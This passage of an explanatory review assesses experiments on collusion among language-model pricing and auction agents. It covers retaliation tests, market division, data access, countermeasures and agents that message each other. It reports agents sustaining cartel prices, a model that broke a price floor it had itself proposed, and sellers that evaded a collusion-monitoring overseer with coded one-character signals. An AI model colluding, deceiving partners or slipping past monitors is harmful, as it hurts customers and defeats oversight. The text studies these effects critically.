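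A sentence about avoiding price wars in an agent's plans might not influence the price it sets, so the researchers tested this with an intervention they call implantation. They took three such sentences from the agents' own plans, then reset each of the 42 runs to an earlier point, replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. They repeated this for each sentence, each agent and each period from 2 to 13, which produced 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

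The implanted sentences raised prices by 0.039 on average. Erasing the insights cannot explain the rise, because sentences about undercutting, implanted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. The agents' writing therefore affects their prices, but the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. It also comes from the first few periods, when the agents were still exploring, so it is weak evidence about what keeps prices high 200 periods later.

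Fish and colleagues also estimated how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower (a coefficient of 0.103). With the undercutting prompt, the coefficient was only 0.022. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, with coefficients of 0.484 and 0.280 respectively, so a reaction would fade over several periods. The researchers interpret this as a pattern of rewards and punishments that is stronger with the profit prompt, which leads to higher prices.

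These coefficients are too small to show punishment. In the worked example, a seller that cares only about its current profit matches a quarter of a rival's price cut, because its best price is 4 + r/4. Tran and Yu calculate that such a seller would match 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut in the market Fish and colleagues used. Even if the rival's price stayed low permanently, the coefficients for the profit prompt imply an eventual response of only 0.103/(1 − 0.484) = 0.20. Tran and Yu also obtained a coefficient of 0.21 from gpt-oss-20b when they told it to consider only the current period, an instruction that removes any reason to punish.

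The theory also predicts that impatient sellers will compete. To test this, Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Prices hardly changed, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. These results don't count against the theory, because the instruction is too mild to test it. With the demand formula in this experiment, the condition derived above gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.39 for sustaining the monopoly price. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 also prefers earlier profit, and it could easily sustain that price.

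### What happens when a rival does cut its price

An agent can wrongly expect its rival to retaliate against a price cut. To test whether the rival would retaliate, Tran and Yu copied a running market and its agents, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared the other agent's next price in the two versions. They used the same random draws in both versions as far as the model provider allowed, so that a difference between them could be attributed to the cut.

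GPT-5.2 responded by matching the cut in full, although a seller interested only in current profit would have followed it by about 37%. When the researchers told it to consider only the current period, it no longer did so. This is better evidence of retaliation than the regression, and it shows that GPT-5.2's retaliation depends on an interest in later profits. (Pairs of patient agents also kept prices high in the experiments of Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.)

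GPT-5.2 retaliated, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine prompted pricing agents that Tran and Yu classified as punishing. Some of the others wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Tran and Yu ran shorter sessions than Fish and colleagues and did not test GPT-4, so the agents in the original study might have behaved differently.

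In a second experiment, Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit against different rivals. Against a rival that always copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high but not to punish price cuts, because this rival never cut first. Against a rival that regularly undercut the monopoly price, the model learned to match cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In pairs trained against the copying rival, a forced 10% price cut was profitable for the copy that made it, because the other copy did not react. In pairs trained against the undercutting rival, the same cut lost money in only four of nine training runs.

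The first kind of pair shows that sellers can behave as if they feared retaliation even when neither would retaliate. That would fit what the agents in Fish and colleagues' study wrote and the prices they charged. A firm that discovered such an agent would not retaliate could undercut it without consequences.

Even a forced price cut that loses money is not quite conclusive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes a result about simpler learning programs in which a rival can lower its price, prices can recover and the cut can lose money, even though the programs' strategies are neither an equilibrium nor a scheme of rewards and punishments. To rule this out, a researcher would have to check every way one seller could deviate, which has been feasible with two possible prices but not with fifteen.

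### Mistakes and business advice as alternative explanations

Sellers may charge high prices simply because they are bad at finding the best price. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had five models set prices for a firm without competitors. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and from period 101 it earned 99% of the best possible profit in 96% of periods. This was a good reason to choose GPT-4, but the test is easier than the main experiment because the same price always earns the same profit when there is no competitor. In the main experiment, a seller that tries a lower price may see its profit fall because the other firm happened to change its price too. The runs in which GPT-4 charged more than the monopoly price also suggest error, since both firms would have earned more by charging less.

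*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) defends the opposite view with an experiment in which five GPT-4 agents, each running a firm, chose how much to produce. The four largest firms, which together held 95% of the market, produced less than the Nash equilibrium quantity. The agents' investment choices were optimal in 99.8% of cases, and the paper argues that agents this capable must be restricting output on purpose. However, an agent can choose the right investment and still misjudge its best quantity against four rivals. The smallest firm produced more than its equilibrium quantity, as a self-interested firm would when its larger rivals restrict output.

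Errors can also push prices in one direction instead of cancelling out. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes sellers that fit the wrong model of demand to their data and then choose the best price according to that model. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* discusses work by Banchio and Mantegazza, who found that programs that learn side by side can make correlated errors about which prices are profitable, and that these errors keep prices high without any punishment.

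Language models may also avoid price wars because they have picked up business advice from their training data. Managers often hear that price wars hurt everyone, and a model could follow this advice whatever its rival does. Fish and colleagues leave open why their agents avoid price wars, because nobody can yet trace such a tendency to particular training documents. They add that texts about antitrust cases, including their own paper, might teach future models to price this way.

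An agent that follows a rule without regard to the market should produce odd results when the experimenter changes something irrelevant. Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which leaves the competitive and monopoly benchmarks in the same relative position. Six of the seven open-weight agents they tested then changed their relative prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, Qwen3-8B's price fell from 1.86 to 0.98. The second result alone would look like almost perfect monopoly pricing, but the agent seems to have been guided by the size of the numbers in its prompt.

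Bichler and colleagues found that how agents receive information also matters. They studied a market with identical products, in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. A seller that slightly undercuts the monopoly price doubles its profit for one period and then earns almost nothing, so the threshold is about one half. Even in this market, agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues, with the full record of both firms' prices, kept prices high. In another version, agents received a summary of past results and chose a set of probabilities every 25 periods, from which a program drew the actual prices. Two such agents drifted towards the competitive price. General business advice alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because both kinds of agents could have followed it. The result is consistent with agents needing to see each other's price movements, but the two versions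 also differ in several other ways.

### Dividing markets instead of raising prices

Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied this in a form of Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Two firms could each produce two goods. One firm could make the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the reverse costs. The price of each good was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of that good. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end, and in each round they saw the results of the previous 15.

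Under competition, both firms sell both goods at a price of 63.33, and each earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes only the good it produces more cheaply and acts as a monopolist in that market, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm that enters the other's market for one round can raise its profit by 200, to 2,000. The condition from the pricing example then gives a threshold of 200/(2,000 − 1,444) = 0.36, so market division should be easier to sustain than the high prices in that example.

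In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the firms divided the two markets completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to customers and what they pay, fell to 73% of its competitive level, compared with 67% under two perfect monopolists. The agents never returned to a market they had left, and the researchers conclude that the agents seem to have understood that returning would provoke retaliation.

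A simpler explanation is that each agent concentrated on its more profitable product. Even under competition, the firm with the lower cost supplies 64% of a good. Lin and colleagues found the same division when the costs were 49 and 50, so a large cost advantage is not necessary, but a small one may be enough for the agents to work out who should make what. They did not force a firm back into the market it had abandoned to see how the other would react. Of the six models they tested, many divided the markets but only a few restricted production at consumers' expense. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

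### Fairness in games over capacity and quantities

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study whether competing language-model agents would cooperate without being told to, and reported in *Shall We Team Up* that the agents could. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied what guides such cooperation in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using agents running on Gemini Pro.

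In one of their games, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, which gives each half the capacity and a net gain of 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, they still get half each, but each agent's net gain rises to 0.9. The network operator's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2, so the agents' cooperation is collusion from the operator's standpoint.

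Agents told to consider only the current round ended up at the Nash equilibrium. Other agents learned to bid low, but they had been told in their prompt that everyone gains if all bids fall by the same factor, and advised to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation with a high one. The experiment therefore shows that the agents could carry out a collusive strategy without communicating, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves. They carried it out with some skill. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 against 0.2 and earned 0.57 while its opponent earned 1.13. It could have earned 0.94 by bidding 0.43 against the same 0.2, but it stayed at 0.1 to invite its opponent to bid lower.

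The second game was a Cournot game with a single good. Two agents began at the Nash equilibrium, where each produced 5 units and earned 25. One agent reduced its quantity to 4, the other followed a round later, and by round 5 each produced 3.75 and earned 28.13, which maximized their joint earnings. Yao and colleagues then made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625. The other raised its own to 5, although 4.69 would have been more profitable in that round, so immediate self-interest doesn't fully explain its response. After the first agent cut its quantity to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

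The agents' written reasoning often referred to fairness, and Yao and colleagues built this into a formula for what agent i appears to maximise:

V_i = π_i + θ_i Σ π_j − (γ_i/2) Σ (x_i − x_j)².

Here π_i is the agent's own payoff, x_i is its bid or quantity, and both sums run over the other agents. θ is the weight the agent gives to the others' payoffs, and γ is the weight it gives to matching their bids or quantities. In the Cournot game, θ rose from 0 to 1 as the agents came to cooperate. When one agent stopped cooperating, the other agent's θ fell to 0 and its γ rose to 1.

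The formula describes the agents' behaviour but does not establish their motive. The researchers infer two weights from the one action each agent takes per round, so many combinations of weights would fit equally well. They also based the rules for how the weights change on the same experiments that the rules are meant to explain.

Two other observations seem to support a role for fairness. Cooperation broke down suddenly when the good was worth much more to one agent than to the other. In larger groups, cooperation also failed when agents saw only the total of all actions, even though the total was all they needed to work out their own payoffs. But in that version they did not know how many opponents they had, so they could not have calculated an equal share.

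The end of the game suggests that fairness was not the agents' ultimate aim. They knew the game would last ten rounds. One agent increased its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and in round 10 an agent produced 5.25, the amount that maximised its own payoff. An agent that cared about the other's payoff in itself would have had no reason to stop cooperating in the last round. Fairness may instead have helped the agents coordinate. Patient agents can sustain many divisions of the gain, and they have to settle on the same one without exchanging messages. An equal split is the obvious choice when the agents are alike, but less obvious when one has much more to gain.

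## What strengthens or breaks collusion in markets

In most of the pricing experiments so far, the sellers were copies of one model with the same instructions and the same data. Pricing agents that firms set up separately will seldom be so alike. Keppo, Li and colleagues therefore tested one difference at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their market uses Fish and colleagues' demand formula, so the competitive price is again 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent's prompt included up to 100 past periods and a discount factor of 0.95 for a patient agent or 0 for a short-sighted one.

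The researchers ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run, and used about 2,235 hours of computing in total. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Periods until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
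| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Both patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient agent and fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Patient agent and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 1,000 |

Prices in the last two rows never stayed close enough to end a run, so these rows give the lower of the two prices in period 1,000.

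Sellers can meet the stopping rule by setting similar prices without colluding, as two short-sighted sellers did at the competitive price. The rule also ends the game before anyone can see whether high prices last. Keppo and colleagues did not force any seller to cut its price, and they say their experiments do not identify how the agents coordinate.

### Patience

In theory, every seller must meet the discount-factor condition for collusion to hold, so one seller with a discount factor of 0 is enough to prevent it, however patient its rival. In the experiment, making one of two patient agents short-sighted reduced the price difference from 22% to 10%, and making both short-sighted removed it.

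A patient seller can achieve most of the remaining 10% alone, although the result looks like half-broken collusion. If it holds its price high, its short-sighted rival earns more by raising its own price part of the way. Under the demand formula, the best price for the patient seller to hold is about 1.64 and the rival's best response is 1.55, for an average 8% above the competitive price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the short-sighted one at 1.60. The second price is a little higher than a short-sighted seller should choose, but the error costs it only about 1% of its profit, and neither price depends on a threat of retaliation.

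The researchers repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, while a patient and a short-sighted agent charged 36% more. Judged by price, collusion again seems weaker in the mixed pair, but its sellers earned more, because the patient pair's price of 2.31 was far above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns about 23.9 per 100 potential customers, barely more than the 22.3 it would earn under competition. If both charge 2.00, the average price in the mixed pair, each earns 33.3, almost 40% more than at 2.31. The percentage above the competitive price is a reasonable measure of harm to customers, but once prices pass the monopoly price, it no longer shows how well the sellers are colluding.

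### Access to rivals' prices

A seller can only punish a price cut that it notices. Keppo and colleagues add this to the grim-trigger model by assuming that a rival detects a cut with probability ρ. In the earlier notation, a seller keeps to the high price if

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_C + ρ(π_C − π_N)).

In the worked example from the previous section, the patience threshold rises from 0.53 when cheating is certain to be detected to 0.69 when the probability of detection, ρ, is one half and 0.92 when it is one tenth. A seller needs the most patience to keep colluding when its rival has poor data, because that rival is the least likely to notice cheating.

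This is roughly what happened when one of two patient agents could see only its own prices, sales and profits. In the run the researchers describe, the less-informed agent chose 1.60 in the second period and kept returning to it. The better-informed agent tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55, where it took customers from its rival. The average price across all ten runs was 7% above the competitive level. The less-informed agent seems to have held its price more from caution than as a collusive strategy, since it said it left the price alone because it lacked data.

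The experiment has no pair in which both agents lack data, so it cannot show whether unequal data or missing data lowered the price. Bichler and colleagues provide better evidence. Their agents with a full record of past periods had kept prices high, while those with a summary had not. To find out why, the researchers returned to the market of Fish and colleagues and changed the agents' set-up step by step. They ran each version below five times for 300 periods, using Gemini 3 Flash. On the price index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises joint profit.

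| What both agents see | Price index |
|---|---|
| Every past period, including the rival's prices | 0.97 |
| Every past period, without the rival's prices | 0.56 |
| Summary, including the rival's prices | 0.53 |
| Summary, without the rival's prices | 0.31 |

The summary lists each price an agent has charged, with the average sales and profit at that price. An agent can learn from it which prices were profitable, but can hardly tell who followed whom in changing prices. When agents instead had to choose from a list of 21 prices, or state probabilities for those prices, the index stayed slightly above 1. Shortening the full record from 100 periods to five also did not lower the index, possibly because five periods are enough to see a rival respond to a price cut.

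The effect of hiding the rival's prices is less certain than the average suggests, because individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. The summary lowered prices in every run. When agents had the full record and saw the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they had neither. In the low-price versions, each seller had little to gain by changing its price alone, so these agents seem to have been competing rather than pricing at random.

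Hiding prices does not always restore competition. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that had the full record with one that had only a summary, in a market with identical products where each unit costs 0.10 and customers pay at most 0.36. When each agent saw the other's prices, customers paid 0.356 on average in the last 100 periods. When the agent with the summary no longer saw its rival's prices, the average fell to 0.26, more than twice the unit cost. That agent could tell from its own sales that customers were buying at high prices, and it took 71% of the profit. Each result comes from a single run.

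### Three, four and five sellers

More sellers should make collusion harder. Each seller gets a smaller share of the joint profit, so it has relatively more to gain from undercutting the others, and a larger group has more trouble settling on a common price. Keppo and colleagues report that three patient agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more, and they conclude that collusion fails with five.

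However, they measured all these percentages against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competitive prices fall as sellers are added, so the comparison understates how far the larger groups' prices were above the competitive level. The table uses benchmarks recalculated from the demand formula. Its last column gives the lowest discount factor at which a grim trigger sustains the price that maximises joint profit.

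| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference | Joint-profit price | Threshold discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 | 0.62 |

In markets with three sellers, the agents charged exactly the price that maximises their joint profit. With two or four sellers, prices were equally far above the competitive price for that number of sellers. With five, they were still 15% above it. The 15% is an underestimate because the five sellers' prices never settled, and it is calculated from 1.51, the lowest price any of them charged in period 1,000.

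Prices seem to have fallen with four and five sellers mainly because the agents had more trouble finding a common price. Three agents met the stopping rule after 208 periods on average, four needed 542, and five did not meet it in any run. The agents' written reasoning also became more defensive as their number grew, which Keppo and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about what the others would do. The temptation to undercut is not enough to explain the fall, because the agents' prompts stated a discount factor of 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.62.

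Keppo and colleagues cite a laboratory study of human sellers, *Two are few and four are many* by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), as confirming that collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. The human sellers chose quantities rather than prices, so their results support the direction of the effect in agents but cannot show whether it is larger or smaller than in people. The agents did not always follow the human pattern, since markets with three agents came closer to the monopoly outcome than markets with two.

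Bichler and colleagues found even less regularity in the market with identical products. Three agents with full records kept raising their prices and undercutting each other, and customers paid 0.26 on average in the last 100 periods. With four such agents, attempts to raise prices failed at first, but from period 74 all four charged the maximum of 0.36 and shared the profit equally. Any of them could have almost quadrupled its profit for one period by charging slightly less. When three sellers had different set-ups, prices ended close to the competitive level, at 0.112 to 0.118. Each market was run only once, so the difference between three and four sellers may be due to chance, but the run with four shows that such a group can sustain the maximum price.

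### Different algorithms

Keppo and colleagues also paired their language model with a Q-learning program. They first trained two such programs against each other until their preferred prices stopped changing, then put one in a market with the language model. In some runs they froze the program, and in others it kept learning. The language model tried to hold a steady price of about 1.55 to 1.59, but the program jumped between prices and often undercut it. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the program was frozen and 8% above it when the program kept learning.

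The researchers conclude that a language model and a Q-learning program cannot read each other's signals, and that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithms. The frozen program was a poor test of whether the two can read each other's signals, because it had learned to respond to another Q-learning program and could not adapt to a new rival. The other Q-learning program could adapt, but it had only 1,000 periods and may still have been experimenting at the end. Bichler and colleagues found that common learning programs, playing each other in the market with identical products, need between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price.

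Differences between algorithms do not always lower prices. Bichler and colleagues used the market of Fish and colleagues to match a language model that had the full record with ten kinds of opponent, with two to six runs for each. One opponent was a simple rule that always charged slightly less than the language model's last price. Both sellers ended up near the monopoly price, with indices of 1.04 and 0.97. The rule undercuts by the same small amount at any price, so the language model loses little by keeping its price high, and the rule's price rises with it.

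Prices were lowest when the opponent used the language model's last price to calculate what each of its own possible prices would have earned, then shifted towards the more profitable ones. The indices were then only 0.04 and 0.05. Opponents that learned only from their own results led to prices in between, with indices from 0.19 to 0.57 for the language model. High prices therefore depend more on how the rival responds to them than on whether it uses the same technology.

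A language model can also profit from competing with a program that learns more slowly, without charging high prices. In the market with identical products, agents that used summaries earned 71% to 72% of all profit over 2,000 periods against four learning programs, mainly by undercutting them before they learned to charge less. Customers kept 72% to 84% of the total gain from trade in these markets, compared with 15% when two language models with full records competed with each other. A firm may therefore have reason to adopt a pricing agent even if the agent never colludes, and prices may rise only later, once its rivals have adopted one too.

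### Different model sizes

A larger and a smaller language model kept prices almost as high as two large ones did. Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, both patient and able to see each other's prices. The mixed pair charged 21% more than the competitive price, compared with 22% for two large models, but took more than twice as long to reach a stable price.

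In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the large model changed its price only 48 times in the first 344 periods and charged 1.82 on average. Its reasoning often mentioned avoiding a price war. The small model changed its price 83 times and charged 1.89 on average before it settled between 1.80 and 1.85. The large model then lowered its price to about 1.75. The researchers describe this as a leader-follower pattern, in which the steadier seller gives the other a price to match so that they don't both have to search for one.

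The follower also had a reason to accept the arrangement. At prices of 1.75 and 1.80, the large model earns about 34.3 per 100 potential customers and the small one 30.0, but the small one would earn only 22.3 under competition. However, the roles come from one run, and both models belong to the same family and learned to reason from the same larger model. The result does not show that models from different developers would settle into such roles as easily.

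Newer models can also keep prices high without sharing the gain. In the market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues paired two agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra. Each saw the other's prices, but one had the full record and the other had a summary. Without extended reasoning, both agents charged the maximum price in almost every period and shared the profit equally. With a medium level of reasoning, the average price was still 0.34, but the agent with the full record took 96% of the profit. This can hardly count as collusion by the payoff test, because the other agent earned almost nothing.

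### Whether computing power makes cartels stable

The experiments on numbers and data suggest that agents face some of the difficulties that make human cartels fragile. In *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, Maymin (2026) argues that AI could remove the most important one, the difficulty of telling whether a cartel member's sales fell because a rival secretly cut its price or because demand declined. In Maymin's model, firms sell many products and demand depends on conditions that nobody observes directly. Deciding whether any combination of these conditions fits the data is "NP-hard", which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

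Firms that cannot solve this problem cannot tell when to punish, so the threat of punishment is empty and they compete. Collusion would become sustainable if they could solve it. This result depends on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. It also needs the stronger assumption that the cases that arise in actual markets are among the hard ones. Maymin concludes that AI is moving markets from competition towards collusion by giving firms more computing power.

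More computing power cannot make a hard class of problems easy, but it does let firms solve larger cases, and Maymin's argument about AI depends on this. A more serious objection is that the model lets all firms see all prices after each period. The proof that detection is hard uses a cartel in which every firm should charge the same fixed price, so a firm could detect a cut by comparing its rival's price with the agreed one. Explaining everyone's sales is hard, but it is unnecessary when prices are public. The argument would be more convincing for markets with secret discounts.

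The experiments that Maymin cites as support do not test the theory, because detection in them is easy. Calvano and colleagues, like Fish and colleagues, gave each seller one product and let it see its rival's prices. Detection was just as easy in the market of Keppo and colleagues, yet five patient agents could not settle on a price, so something other than detection must have prevented them. Replacing a large model with one less than half its size barely changed the price. Maymin correctly predicts that transparency helps collusion, as the experiments with hidden prices and summaries show, but this also follows from the ordinary theory of repeated games.

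### Instructions, damages and an added seller

One countermeasure is to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-5-mini's prompt, without explaining how to follow it, and ran each condition five times. The average price set by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, which is 29% below the competitive price and just above the production cost of 1 per unit.

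The instruction does much more than restore competition. At 1.04, each seller earns about 2.2 per 100 potential customers, a tenth of its competitive profit. Without colluding, either one could have earned about 7.8 by raising its price to 1.33 while the other stayed at 1.04. The agents seem to have treated any substantial profit as suspect. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents also charged only 1.05 without the instruction, so the model may drop to near-cost prices whenever its prompt steers it away from long-run profit. With the instruction, only the pair with unequal data ended close to the competitive price, at 1.44. A firm would have little reason to accept an instruction with these effects, and Keppo and colleagues add that regulators would struggle to verify what a firm's prompt contains.

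A warning had a much weaker effect on another model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three interventions. Without intervention, 76% of runs with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average was already below the competitive price. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. The two studies used different models and wording, and it is unclear which difference explains why this warning did too little when the earlier instruction did too much.

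Garra's second intervention deducted expected damages from the agents' payoffs, following Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of cartels under antitrust law. Harrington found that a fixed fine does not change the price on which a continuing cartel finally settles, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The worked example from the previous section shows why. If both sellers charge p, each earns (p − 2)(12 − p). Subtracting a fixed expected fine leaves the most profitable price at 7, so the fine matters only if it is large enough to make the cartel give up altogether. Now suppose each seller expects to pay back a share k of its overcharge, where k is the probability of detection multiplied by the damages per unit of overcharge. Its profit becomes

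(12 − p)[(p − 2) − k(p − 5.33)].

The most profitable joint price falls to 6.58 if k is one fifth, and to the competitive price of 5.33 if k is one half.

In Garra's experiment, damages brought the agents with the profit prompt close to the competitive price, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant. Damages would be harder to set in a real market, because calculating the overcharge requires the competitive price, which an experimenter can work out from the demand formula but a regulator would have to estimate. Such damages also penalize sellers who have not colluded but whose prices are high by mistake or because they follow a patient rival.

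The third intervention, an additional seller that behaved randomly and took customers from the other two, had the strongest effect. Both prompts then led to prices below the competitive level, which means the agents charged less than self-interested competitors would have. Unlike Keppo and colleagues, Garra recalculated that level for the larger market, so the result doesn't come from an outdated benchmark. To use this method in a real market, an authority would have to run such a seller or pay someone to do so. Garra calls the evidence preliminary, and because DeepSeek-V3.1 had seldom reached monopoly prices, the interventions had less collusion to reduce than they would have had with GPT-4.

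Other measures used against human cartels have less evidence behind them. Idowu and colleagues point to penalties that lowered collusion among Q-learning programs, but leniency for the first member to confess has only been proposed for AI agents. Under their proposal, the first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its records would escape punishment, and later reporters would receive less leniency. A developer could try to get around any such scheme by slightly altering a punished agent and re-releasing it as new. Idowu and colleagues expect leniency to be particularly effective against tacit collusion, but sellers that only watch each other's prices have no agreement to report.

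## Agreements made by message and secret alliances

Agents that can write to each other can make explicit agreements, and they can reach them sooner than agents that cannot communicate. In the worked example, two patient sellers could remain stuck at the competitive price of 5.33, but if one proposes a price of 7 by message and the other accepts, both can raise their prices in the same period. An agent can also use messages to choose one partner among several rivals, to share information the partner cannot observe, such as a cost or a hand of cards, and to say how it will respond to a broken promise.

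Messages do not change the payoffs, however. Game theorists call them cheap talk because sending them costs nothing and commits nobody. A seller with a discount factor below 0.53 would still undercut the price of 7 after promising not to, and a threat deters a rival only if the rival expects the sender to carry it out. A seller can also use a false promise to lure its rivals into raising their prices first. Without messages, a seller that wants its rivals to charge more usually has to raise its own price first and lose customers while it waits for them to follow.

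In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price agreement it had proposed in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. Three models each ran a vending machine and bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed. If every customer goes to the cheapest of three machines, such a cut costs the seller one cent per bottle and triples its sales.

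### Price floors in double auctions

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, measured how messages between sellers affect asking prices and trades. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded units of metal for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each round, a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their bid and ask. In ten sessions, every seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not specify what the messages were for. In another ten sessions, the sellers could not message each other.

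With messages, the sellers asked for more than $90 on average, and their asks moved closer together over time. Without messages, they no longer asked for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. The effect on trades was much smaller. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals. Its last column is a rough estimate of how many lots the sellers sold, out of a possible 150. It is their total profit divided by their average profit per lot.

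| Sellers (all GPT-4.1) | Trade price | Total profit of the five sellers | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 87.71 (86.18–89.69) | 613 (385–919) | 79 |
| With messages | 90.52 (88.06–92.87) | 451 (381–521) | 43 |
| With messages and an overseer | 86.24 (85.15–87.30) | 365 (258–481) | 58 |
| With messages and pressure from the CEO | 96.26 (95.84–96.60) | 378 (200–593) | 23 |

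Buyers paid about $2.80 more per lot when the sellers could talk, but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The sellers seem to have earned less, because they sold only about half as many lots. One reason is that, under the midpoint rule, a seller that asks for a dollar more receives only 50 cents more if the bid stays the same, and it risks not trading at all. By the payoff test, this was a poor cartel because it probably left the buyers worse off but did not make the sellers better off.

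Any price between $80 and $100 would clear this market, since five sellers would want to sell and five buyers would want to buy, but Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price. A price above $90 therefore shows only that the sellers got more than half of the gain from a trade, which they could also do by bargaining hard on their own. The comparison between sessions with and without messages is better evidence because it does not depend on this benchmark.

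The pressure in the last row came from a paragraph added to the prompt as a message from the company's CEO. In it, the CEO threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins and said management was tracking the average price of their closed trades. Tracking that average rewards high prices rather than high profits, so a seller could do well by trading rarely at high prices, without coordinating with anyone. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may simply have been reluctant to lower their prices.

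The overseer was another agent that read the sellers' messages. The prompt warned the sellers that they would lose their licence for collusion. If the overseer gave their messages the highest score for collusion, the program cut all later messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent signs such as "~" or "↓", which the others could read as proposals to hold or lower the price. Trade prices still ended up slightly lower than in the sessions without messages.

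### Talk of cartels in a smaller auction

An informal study, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, used a similar auction with three sellers, three buyers and eight rounds. The agents were instructed to maximise their cumulative profit and told that they could message buyers and sellers or remain silent. Agents running on each of the thirteen models proposed minimum prices. Some sellers also took turns getting the best price, and one told another to sit out a round.

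The experimenters counted such cases by having o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, read each game's logs and score the agents' conduct for illegality on a scale up to 10. o3 was also one of the models being judged. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The scores reflect o3's assessment of the logs and don't measure buyers' losses.

Some of the highest scores went to deals that did not involve a price floor. When the experimenters blocked messages between agents on the same side of the market, sellers made arrangements with buyers instead. In one, a seller running on DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 59 while it asked for 11, so that they would trade at the midpoint of 35. The extreme bid and ask were meant to match the two with each other ahead of their rivals. The seller and buyer form a coalition against the other traders, and the buyer may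 even pay less than it would have otherwise. In most markets, a price agreement between a buyer and a seller is ordinary bargaining.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the sellers had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83 and should now hold their asks at 85. Measuring how much of the rise came from the agreement would require running the same game, with the same costs and valuations, without the messages. The results of Agrawal and colleagues are a reason for caution, because their sellers' talk affected asks much more clearly than trades.

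### The vending-machine cartel

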